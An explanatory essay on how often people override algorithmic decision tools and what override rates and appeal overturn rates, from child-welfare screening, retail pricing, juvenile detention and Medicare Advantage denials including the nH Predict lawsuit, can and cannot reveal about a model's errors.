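In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault let researchers check overrides against scores known to be wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a tool that scores risk from 1 to 20. After its launch in August 2016, a glitch fed the tool some incorrect data, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used 11,802 reports to recalculate the correct scores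 and examine what workers had done.

The tool labeled the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They declined to investigate 34% of all the reports with this label and 43% of those labeled by mistake, so an overridden label was about a quarter more likely to be wrong than a typical label. If 20% of all labels had been wrong, about 25% of the overridden ones would have been. The overrides provided some evidence of errors, but most of them could still have been disagreements with correctly calculated labels.

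Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations mostly supported these decisions. Social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. This is only a partial check, because there were no such results for reports that workers turned down, and offering services is itself a judgment call.

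The fault was also fairly easy to work around because workers could still look up the correct records, hear the caller's account, and draw on experience from before the tool existed. If a model has the right data but has learned the wrong pattern from it, looking up the records may not help as much. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the glitch if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Workers made good corrections in individual cases, but the software kept producing wrong scores.

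### Randomly blocking overrides

The most direct way to see the outcome of a rejected recommendation is to carry it out anyway. That would be hard to justify in bail or child abuse cases, but a shop can do it with prices. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts and managers can override them, but only to lower the price. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that randomly blocked some of these overrides without telling the managers.

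The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of the overrides with the worse profit forecasts from the company. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because the managers' prices were losing money on some of these products, which probably made the baseline profit small.

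The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides of every kind. This time, blocking had no significant effect on overall profit. But among the half of the overrides with better forecasts, blocking reduced profit, so those managers had been improving on the algorithm. Among the worse half, blocking seemed to raise profit again, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

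Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount, because managers sometimes cut a price to clear excess stock, and the cost of leaving that stock unsold might only show up at the end of the season. Still, these experiments avoid the main problem with the court and parole studies because they randomized which overrides took effect.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports similarly mixed results at a car parts retailer. Merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones.

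### When an override is good evidence of an error

The usual argument for overrides is that people have private information, meaning relevant facts the model lacks. A hotline worker hears the caller's voice, and a fashion manager may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. Private information could also explain the car-parts result, since a tool has less sales history to learn from when a product is newer. By contrast, a probation officer who raises someone's risk level because of a criminal record the score already includes adds no new fact.

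Extra information, however, improves some judges' decisions and worsens others'. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' own release decisions from the data available to the algorithm. Such a model reproduces how a judge usually decides from that data, without anything else the judge considered. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the extra information was useful to them. It was making the weaker judges' decisions worse, since they did worse than their model. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

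People also need feedback on past decisions to learn which facts matter, and an override often removes that feedback. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have been harmless if released. A probation officer who tightens supervision can conclude that it worked if there is no new arrest, or that the person was dangerous all along if there is one. The feedback people do get can also mislead them. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. These studies didn't test whether better feedback would improve overrides, but random blocking of the kind Zalando used would at least provide some feedback.

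Incentives also affect overrides, since people may override a recommendation they believe or follow one they doubt. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed. The fall in overrides reflected the election calendar rather than an improvement in the algorithm.

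A recommendation can also change how much blame a decision-maker risks. For example, a judge who followed a lenient recommendation can cite it if the released defendant commits a crime. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and considers this kind of explanation consistent with the results. If the explanation is right, some judges who follow a recommendation may privately disagree with it.

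Override logs don't record all disagreement. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in the US pretrial system, including the officers who calculate defendants' risk scores. Virginia requires officers to justify a formal override in writing. But some officers said they had influenced the score through the information they entered, which can leave no trace. For example, officers have some freedom to decide what counts as a job when they enter whether a defendant is employed. The log then shows an officer agreeing with a score that the officer had already adjusted.

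Overrides are most informative when the person making them is equally willing to correct the model in either direction. Federal probation officers had good reason to be cautious, since officers are blamed when someone under light supervision commits a crime but rarely for supervising someone unnecessarily. Because nearly all their overrides were upward, they could reveal some scores that were too low but almost none that were too high.

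## Override rates as performance measures

Two models with the same override rate can perform very differently. The rate is still an attractive score for a model, or for the people using it, because it is easy to calculate from overrides the software has already logged.

### Two models with the same rate

Suppose two models each handle 1,000 cases. Model A is wrong in 100 of them, and its users override 90 of those wrong outputs and 10 correct ones. Model B is wrong in 300, and its users override 30 of those wrong outputs and 70 correct ones.

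| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 100 | 300 |
| Errors that users overrode | 90 | 30 |
| Correct outputs that users overrode | 10 | 70 |
| **Override rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 90% | 30% |
| Errors among the 900 accepted outputs | 10 | 270 |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 340 |

The last row assumes that overriding an error leads to the right decision and overriding a correct output leads to a wrong one. Model A's users cut the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 20, and Model B's users raised it from 300 to 340. Model B's users overrode 10% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they would have done just as well by overriding one case in ten at random.

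### What moves the rate when the model stays the same

When a model produces a risk score, its override rate depends partly on the threshold chosen for triggering an alert, so the rate can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose 100 patients score above 50% on a sepsis model, and 60 of them have sepsis. Another 200 patients score between 20% and 50%, and 50 of them have it. Suppose also that clinicians override exactly the alerts for patients without sepsis. With the threshold at 50%, they override 40 of 100 alerts. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 20%, they override 190 of 300, or 63%, but the alerts now cover 110 patients with sepsis instead of 60.

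The mix of cases can have an even larger effect. In the Brigham intensive care units, clinicians overrode 88.5% of all alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about a patient's age. If a similar unit with 1,000 typical alerts a month switched on rules that added 1,000 age alerts, its overall override rate would fall from 88.5% to about 45%, even if clinicians treated every type of alert as before.

Users tend to choose whichever response the software makes easier, and this affects the override rate. If an override requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval, some people will accept outputs they disagree with. A heavy workload strengthens this effect. A hurried doctor will dismiss a pop-up that blocks the screen, which raises the rate, while a hurried clerk will probably leave a pre-filled answer in place, which lowers it.

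Staff seniority could affect the override rate. Experienced staff may notice more errors and worry less about contradicting the system, but they may also dismiss good advice because they trust their own habits. If a department replaces half of its senior staff with new recruits, its override rate may change for reasons unrelated to the model.

Automation bias lowers the override rate while making decisions worse. Suppose Model A's users come to trust it and stop checking half of its outputs. They now catch 45 errors instead of 90 and override 5 correct outputs instead of 10. The override rate falls from 10% to 5%, which looks like an improvement, but the number of wrong final decisions rises from 20 to 60. Users of a good model may be especially prone to this, because after months of rarely finding an error they have little reason to keep checking.

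### Reading a high rate as a bad model

Clinicians may override most alerts even when most of those alerts are sound, as happened with the kidney alerts at Vanderbilt. In US juvenile detention centers, some overrides have nothing to do with the accuracy of the score.

*Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart, 2006), a guide for the Annie E. Casey Foundation's program to reduce the detention of children, describes how juvenile detention centers screen young people after an arrest. An intake worker adds up points for things like the alleged offense and past arrests. The total is meant to reflect the risk that the young person will commit another offense or miss a court date before the case is decided. Those who score below a cutoff should be released or, in some places, placed in an alternative such as home detention. A worker who detains a low-scoring youth anyway has made a "detain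 override".

When centers first adopted such a tool, they often overrode more than half of the scores that pointed to release. Steinhart attributes some of these overrides to parents who were slow to pick up their children or refused to come. A worker may also override a score because the youth seems suicidal, which the score deliberately leaves out. In both situations, the score can be accurate about the risk of reoffending, and the worker can agree with it, but the log still shows an override.

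Other overrides do point to a fault. If the designers left an offense off the list, workers may use overrides to detain everyone arrested for it. A manager who sees only a 50% override rate can't tell whether workers are overriding because an offense was left off the list or because a parent wasn't available.

### Reading a low rate as a good model or as proof of human oversight

In 2014 the Polish government introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. The software calculated the profile from 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and length of unemployment. The system was initially meant to advise clerks, who could accept or reject the result. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases.

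That figure is weak evidence that clerks agreed with the profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's profile, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centers called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. After the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis in 2018, the government decided to abolish it.

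The national figure, an average near 1%, also doesn't distinguish between offices that worked very differently. In many, the computer effectively decided, while in others clerks treated its result as one part of a broader assessment.

Organizations sometimes cite users' ability to override a model as evidence that a human is in charge. The Polish clerks had that power on paper, but they could not have corrected more errors than the number of profiles they overrode. If the profiles were wrong in 10% of cases, clerks who overrode 1% of all profiles corrected at most a tenth of the errors, even if every override was right. If the profiles were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the same clerks could have caught every error. A low override rate is therefore compatible with both excellent oversight of a very good model and almost no oversight of a bad one.

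A higher override rate doesn't prove oversight either, as Model B's users show. A more direct test is to plant cases with outputs known to be wrong and count how many of them users catch. The software fault in Allegheny County was in effect an accidental test of this kind.

### Ceilings on overrides in juvenile detention

Some organizations give staff a target for the override rate. Steinhart reports that the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a research organization that designed several of the early screening tools, proposed a ceiling of 15% on detain overrides. Advisers to the Casey program generally suggested a maximum of 15 to 20%. The foundation imposed no formal limit, but the guide treats anything above 25% as a sign that the screening system needs immediate repairs.

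These override rates are percentages of the youths whose scores qualify them for release or an alternative program. If a center screens 200 young people, 100 of them qualify, and workers detain 20 of those, the override rate is 20%. Dividing by all 200 would give 10%, which Steinhart calls a false low rate.

The ceiling is meant to prevent unnecessary detention. Screening is supposed to hold all young people to the same objective criteria, and it can't do that if staff keep overriding the score. Steinhart adds that officials had often abused "protection of the minor" as a reason to lock up healthy children with attentive families.

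Arithmetic also supports some limit on overrides. In studies of two early screening tools, in San Francisco and Broward County, Florida, fewer than 6% of the released youths failed, meaning they reoffended or missed court. Suppose 6 of every 100 low-scoring youths would fail if the center released them all. Workers who detain 15 of the 100 must then be detaining at least nine who would not have failed, however good their judgment. The real failure rate for the whole group could be higher, because the studies couldn't observe youths whom workers had detained. Steinhart notes that sites in the program had rarely carried out formal validation studies, so few centers could check their own failure rate, and most were limiting overrides of scores whose accuracy they hadn't tested.

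When override rates are "too high", the guide recommends checking for offenses missing from the scoring list and for override reasons so vague that they are easily overused. It also recommends requiring supervisor approval for every override, training workers who resist the procedure, and making sure alternatives to detention exist for youths with mid-range scores. This is a sensible response because it starts by looking for the cause.

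A numerical ceiling doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Suppose managers cap overrides at 5% for both models in the first example. Model A's users have to give up 50 of their 100 overrides. Even if they keep only correct ones, they now miss 50 errors, so wrong final decisions rise from 20 to 50. Model B's users were overriding more or less at random, so if they halve their overrides, wrong decisions fall from 340 to 320. Managers can't tell from the override rate whether a ceiling will improve decisions or make them worse.

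Staff can meet a ceiling on override rates without changing what happens to anyone. Many juvenile detention centers have a category of "special or mandatory" cases, which they detain whatever the score, such as when a court has issued a warrant. Steinhart warns against putting too many children in this category. A center that did so could report fewer overrides while locking up just as many low-scoring youths. Staff can also adjust the score through the information they enter, as some pretrial officers told Riley.

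### nH Predict and the 1% target

An organization can set a target for how closely staff follow a prediction instead of how often they override it. The best-known example concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving the hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. naviHealth manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people.

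A naviHealth employee enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The tool compares them with a database of 6 million patients and estimates a length of stay. It estimated 17 days for one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The closest thing to an override is approving more days than the tool predicted.

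In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on internal naviHealth documents. According to the documents, case managers in 2022 had a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days the tool projected. The company narrowed the target to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the tool projected 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays were supposed to add up to less than 101 days.

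A group target leaves some room for individual judgment, because one patient can stay longer if another leaves early. But the 2023 figure also included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back to the hospital. If these counted like any other stay, a patient who was expected to stay 15 days but got sicker and returned to the hospital after three would have improved the case manager's figure, leaving 12 spare days for other patients.

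Three former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target put them at risk of discipline, including dismissal, whether or not the extra days were justified. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for filing documents late and missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. The company replied that the target was one of several measures, that it wasn't applied to the care of individual patients, and that supervisors looked into why employees missed it. The company also denied giving employees incentives to use the tool to deny care.

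Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth over denials that they attribute to nH Predict. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that the company holds employees to within 1% of the prediction and disciplines or fires those who deviate. The complaint cites STAT's article for the 1% target, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure.

In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026), UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps staff and families plan for discharge. Care coordinators, its name for the case managers, also use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. UnitedHealth says that coordinators can approve more care but can't deny it, and that they refer cases they can't approve to a physician. It maintains that only these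 physicians issue denials, based on Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. It argues that the coordinators' performance metrics are therefore irrelevant to the lawsuit.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed about the relevance. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines care coordinators. The court did not decide whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The case was ongoing in September, when the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts.

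UnitedHealth's and the former employees' accounts could both be partly true. Even if a physician makes every denial and never looks at the prediction, the coordinator still decides whether to approve more days or refer the case. A length-of-stay target gives the coordinator a reason to refer more patients around the predicted date, and some of those referrals will end in denials. One could test this by checking whether coordinators began referring similar patients earlier when the target went from 3% to 1%.

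The target also undermines the most obvious check on the tool, which is to compare predicted stays with actual ones. If staff are under pressure to end stays on the predicted date, the two will match even when the predictions are a poor guide to how much care patients need. A prediction of 17 days for someone who needs 30 will look accurate if the insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient goes home.

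### When a change in the rate reveals a fault

The override rate is most useful for comparing an alert with its own past. If the same clinicians in the same unit have overridden one type of alert about 60% of the time for months, and the rate jumps to 75% in a week, something has probably changed. Most factors that make comparisons between hospitals or models misleading, such as case mix and seniority, don't usually change that quickly.

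The 15-point jump in the weekly override rate could be chance if there were few alerts. With a true rate of 60% and n independent alerts, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). For 20 alerts that is 11 percentage points, so the jump could easily be noise. For 500 alerts it is 2.2 points, so the jump is almost seven standard deviations and can't reasonably be chance. Real rates will vary somewhat more than this, because one patient or one irritated doctor can account for many overrides.

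A jump in one rule's override rate can still point to a fault, even though Aaron and colleagues found that the frequency of comments was useless for identifying faulty rules. They compared different rules, and some rules may attract more comments whether or not they are faulty. Tracking a single rule over time avoids that problem. If a laboratory suddenly began sending all its potassium results in a format that the software can't read, clinicians would override the digoxin alert more often. When the rate jumps, staff should still check whether anyone changed the threshold, the screen layout or the override procedure that week, and then read some of the overridden alerts.

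Watching for changes in the override rate won't reveal a fault present since launch, such as a drug missing from a rule's list, because there is no earlier normal rate to compare with. It can also miss faults that users only partly notice. In Allegheny County, workers overrode 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels and 34% of all such labels. If a fifth of the labels were mistaken, workers must have overridden about 32% of the correct ones. A fault that corrupted one label in five would then have raised the override rate by only about two points, from 32% to 34%.

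### What to report beside the rate

Anyone reporting an override rate should state which responses counted as overrides, which cases were in the denominator, any targets or approval rules, and the dates when thresholds or screens changed. They should also split the rate by site, type of output, user group, and whether the override raised or lowered a score.

Even with all of this, the override rate won't give the model's accuracy unless someone reviews a sample of cases that includes accepted outputs as well as overrides. Suppose Model C is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, and its users catch 90 of those errors and override 10 correct outputs. Its override rate is 10% and 90% of its overrides are appropriate, as for Model A, but it makes three times as many errors. Reviewing only the overrides would miss the 210 errors that users accepted.

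So reviewers also need a random sample of accepted outputs. Let r be the override rate, p the share of overridden outputs that were wrong, and q the share of accepted outputs that were wrong. Then

**model error rate = r·p + (1−r)·q**

For Model A, p is 90% and q is 1.1%, which gives an error rate of 10%. Model C has the same p but a q of 23.3%, which gives an error rate of 30%. This calculation requires reviewers to judge the output itself as well as the user's response. Under the same assumption as in the first table, the share of final decisions that are wrong is r·(1−p) + (1−r)·q. All three models have an override rate of 10%, but this share is 2% for Model A, 34% for Model B and 22% for Model C.

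## Appeals against insurance denials

An appeal leads to a second decision on the same case, which an override usually doesn't. If the reviewer reverses the first decision, that decision may have been an error. US health insurance is a good place to test this inference, because the government collects figures on denials, appeals and reversals from Medicare Advantage insurers, whose private plans now cover more than half of the people on Medicare.

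### From request to independent review

About 99% of Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization for some services, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. Prior authorization means that the insurer has to agree to cover the care before the patient receives it.

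A woman in the hospital with a broken hip may need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy during recovery from an illness, injury or operation. The hospital sends the insurer a request with her records. The insurer, or a contractor acting for it, can approve the request, deny it, or approve part of it, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. In 2025, insurers had 14 days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one, though they answered half of standard requests within about a day.

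If an insurer denies coverage, the patient or the provider can appeal. The insurer first reviews its own decision. If it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent review entity, an outside body that can overrule the insurer. Some cases continue to an administrative law judge. Most public statistics on appeals come from the first stage, so the overturned denials they include are usually ones the insurer itself reversed.

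### What the national figures count

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of those denials (roughly 470,000), and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed (roughly 380,000). Insurers therefore overturned about 9.3% of all their denials.

These figures mix human and automated decisions. An insurer may use staff, fixed rules, predictive models or some combination, but it reports only totals for each of its government contracts. The totals don't show which denials involved a model, or even which service the patient wanted. An insurer's overturn rate is therefore not the overturn rate of its model. Because nobody appeals an approval, the figures can reveal only adverse errors, which harm the person the decision is about.

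KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

The 2025 Medicare Advantage overturn rate of 67% is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because it covers only standard requests at six large insurers and KFF weighted each insurer by enrollment instead of number of appeals. Kaiser Permanente overturned just 40% of its appealed denials in 2025. Its members had appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, so weighting by enrollment probably gives Kaiser far more influence on the average than weighting by appeals would.

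The most detailed figures concern skilled nursing and come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG). The report uses data on requests that 19 insurers and their contractors processed in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed.

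Half of the requests went to naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that owns nH Predict. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. HHS OIG questioned whether contractors were getting enough training and oversight. The 97% is not a test of nH Predict's estimates, because the denials were decisions about whether to admit a patient and nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay.

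*Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) gives the counts behind the 95% figure, 2,313 reversals in 2,445 appeals. UnitedHealth received 42% of these appeals and reversed its denial in 99.7% of them, all but about three. The other insurers together still reversed about 91% of their denials on appeal, so the high rate isn't limited to UnitedHealth.

### How many denials could be wrong

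If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld denial was correct, then 2,313 of the 2,445 appealed skilled-nursing denials were wrong and 132 were correct. Nobody appealed the other 11,000 or so of the roughly 13,500 denials, so the figures don't show how many of those were wrong.

If all of the unappealed denials were correct, 2,313 of the 13,500 denials were wrong, or 17.1%. If all of the unappealed denials were wrong, only the 132 upheld denials were correct, and 99.0% were wrong. (Using the rounded percentages instead of the counts gives 99.1%.) These figures are called worst-case bounds because they assume nothing about the cases that nobody reviewed.

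With an appeal rate a and an overturn rate v, the bounds are

**lowest share of wrongful denials = a·v**

**highest share of wrongful denials = a·v + (1−a)**

The gap between the bounds is 1−a, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so changing the overturn rate moves both bounds by the same amount. If insurers had overturned half of the skilled-nursing appeals instead of 95%, the bounds would have been 9% and 91%, still 82 percentage points apart.

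HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two more expensive kinds of care in the same month. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions, typically for more than 25 days. The table applies the formula to both and to the national figures for all services.

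| Service | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Lowest share wrongful | Highest share wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.0% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

Insurers overturned skilled-nursing denials on appeal more than twice as often as the other two kinds. But fewer skilled-nursing patients appealed, so the lowest possible shares of denials that were wrong are fairly close across the three kinds.

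The order changes if you count reversals as a share of all requests. Insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54% of those for inpatient rehabilitation and 12% of those for skilled nursing. As a result, they issued and later reversed denials for about 8% of all requests for long-term care hospitals, 7% for inpatient rehabilitation and 2% for skilled nursing. A patient requesting skilled nursing was the least likely to go through a denial and a reversal, though someone comparing only overturn rates would conclude that skilled nursing had the worst problem.

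### An expert review of randomly chosen denials

A 2022 HHS OIG study avoided the problem of unappealed cases by having experts review a random sample of all Medicare Advantage denials, appealed or not. They found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules (Connole, 2026, *95% of SNF Denials of Care by MA Plans Overturned, Says OIG*), as did 18% of the denied payment requests. Common causes of these denials included insurers applying criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules, insurers saying that a file lacked documents when it had enough, and processing errors by people or software.

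The 13% is below the lowest possible share for skilled nursing, 17.1%, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. The 2022 study covered many services, and its denials were at least two years older. Since the 2024 plan year, insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where these exist, which should have reduced a common cause of wrongful denials. And the experts were checking whether a request met the coverage rules, whereas an insurer deciding an appeal may have new documents or other reasons to reverse its denial.

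A comparison with the figures for all services is a little fairer, since 13% falls between their bounds of 9.3% and 97.8%. If 13% of denials were still wrongful in 2024, and the insurers' decisions on appeal were always right, then patients and providers appealed about 71% of the wrongful denials and less than 3% of the correct ones. Only about 4% of the unappealed denials would then have been wrong.

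An overturn rate of 81% is compatible with an error rate of 13% among all denials, as long as people mostly appeal the wrongful ones. But that would require patients and providers to be remarkably good at recognizing wrongful denials and remarkably willing to fight them. It seems more likely that more than 13% of denials in 2024 were wrongful, that some of the overturned denials weren't errors, or both.

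### Why an insurer might reverse a correct denial

The simplest reason for a reversal is a missing document. If a hospital submits the physical therapist's notes only on appeal, the first decision may have been correct based on the original file. A model given only that file would need better input, and retraining it to approve similar files could make it worse. However, the 2022 review also found insurers asking for documents they didn't need, so a reversal that follows new paperwork doesn't prove that the original denial was reasonable.

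An insurer may also reverse a denial because defending it costs more than it is worth. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) raises the possibility that insurers who expect few appeals would rather reverse a denial than let the case go further. Traditional Medicare pays about $16,000 for an average skilled-nursing stay. At that price, an insurer could deny 100 stays and concede all 18 appeals without checking whether those denials were correct. It would pay $288,000 for the 18 stays and avoid paying $1.3 million for the other 82, minus whatever it spends on other care for those patients.

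Independent review gives the insurer another reason to concede, because a ruling for the patient hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's published quality score. An insurer that is 80% sure of its denial still runs a one-in-five risk of such a ruling if it upholds the denial, which it can avoid by reversing the denial itself.

The same independent review might instead make insurers check their denials more carefully on appeal. HHS OIG has suggested that this may be why Medicare Advantage has a higher overturn rate than Medicaid managed care and the marketplace, where upheld denials don't automatically go to an outside reviewer. If that is right, most of the additional reversals correct wrong denials. If insurers are mainly protecting their ratings, the overturn rate would also be high, but many of the reversals could be of correct denials.

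Comparing types of care helps only a little in explaining why insurers concede appeals. Insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 95% of those for skilled nursing. If they cared only about avoiding the outside reviewer, they would concede both kinds of appeal equally readily. They may also be weighing the cost of paying for care against the cost of fighting the appeal, since conceding is more expensive for long-term care hospitals, where an average stay costs traditional Medicare $43,000. The same difference could arise if their skilled-nursing denials are less justified.

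In Medicaid managed care in 2025, UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials, while the other large insurers that KFF could compare overturned between 22% and 48%. UnitedHealth's initial denials might be much worse than its competitors', or its appeals policy might be more generous. Finding out would require reading the case files. HHS OIG plans to do this for a sample of requests for care after a hospital stay, which should be more informative than another year of overturn rates.

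### Whether the unappealed denials are also wrong

The reasons above suggest that overturn rates exaggerate how often denials are wrong. The opposing argument is that most wrongful denials are never appealed, so the number of reversals greatly understates the harm.

People have many reasons not to appeal that are unrelated to whether the denial was correct. The patient may be frail or confused, and the family may not know that insurers reverse most appealed denials. Initial denials delayed the requested care by five to six days on average in the HHS OIG data, and many plans charge members for each extra day in the hospital, so a family might reasonably take the patient home and manage as best it can. HHS OIG concluded from the 95% overturn rate that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and said the rate raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

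If the decision to appeal were unrelated to the merits of the case, appealed denials would resemble a random sample, and insurers would reverse about 95% of all skilled-nursing denials on appeal. That assumption is extreme, but national figures offer some support for a weaker version. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials every year in that period. If only people with the strongest cases had appealed in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker, and the overturn rate should have dropped noticeably. Apparently, insurers would have reversed many other denials if people had appealed them.

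The trend isn't conclusive, since insurers may have become more willing to concede and the mix of requests may have changed. The 2022 review also points the other way, because it found that most denied requests, appealed or not, didn't meet the coverage rules. The most plausible reading is that people with wrongful denials are more likely to appeal than people with correct ones, but that many still don't. The appeal figures can't show how many wrongful denials go unappealed.

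### The 90% claim in the UnitedHealth lawsuit

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time comes from *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. According to the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), his insurer stopped covering his nursing-home care on July 20, less than three weeks after it began paying, and rejected the family's appeal.

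The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth uses a model it knows to have "a 90% error rate". Later in the complaint, they base this figure on the claim that over 90% of denials are reversed, either by the insurer on appeal or by an administrative law judge. They make this claim "upon information and belief", which lawyers write when they believe something but can't yet prove it. When the figure was spreading on social media again in September 2026, Potter (2026) explained in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that it refers to the share of challenged denials that were reversed.

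An overturn rate of 90% is believable. HHS OIG later found an even higher rate for naviHealth's denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, although the lawsuit mainly concerns patients whose coverage ended partway through their care.

The plaintiffs' own numbers don't establish a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If people appeal 0.2% of denials and win 90% of those appeals, the worst-case bounds on the share of wrongful denials are 0.18% and 99.98%. The complaint takes the 0.2% from a study of marketplace plans in 2021, so it is a poor fit for Medicare Advantage, where people appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024.

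Even a reliable error rate for denials wouldn't be an error rate for nH Predict. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 estimates, the insurer issues 100 denials, patients appeal 10 and the insurer reverses 9. The overturn rate is 90%, but the reversals concern only 9 of the 1,000 estimates, and the other 991 could be very accurate or very inaccurate. If physicians issue the denials without relying on the tool, as UnitedHealth maintains, a reversal is evidence about the physician's decision rather than the tool's estimate.

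It is also unclear what counts as an error. If the tool predicts 17 days and the patient needs 18, most people would call that a good estimate, but the patient could still win an appeal over the last day. A proper test would take a random sample of patients, have clinicians judge how many days of care each one needed, and compare those judgments with the tool's predictions. Actual lengths of stay couldn't replace the clinicians' judgments, because staff had targets for matching stays to the tool's estimates.

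UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (September 2026) denies nearly all of the plaintiffs' allegations. It objects that one allegation, about claim denials, seems to draw on data from the whole Medicare Advantage market instead of the company's own plans. This is a fair objection to using market-wide figures against a single company, but it does not apply to HHS OIG's figures for naviHealth.

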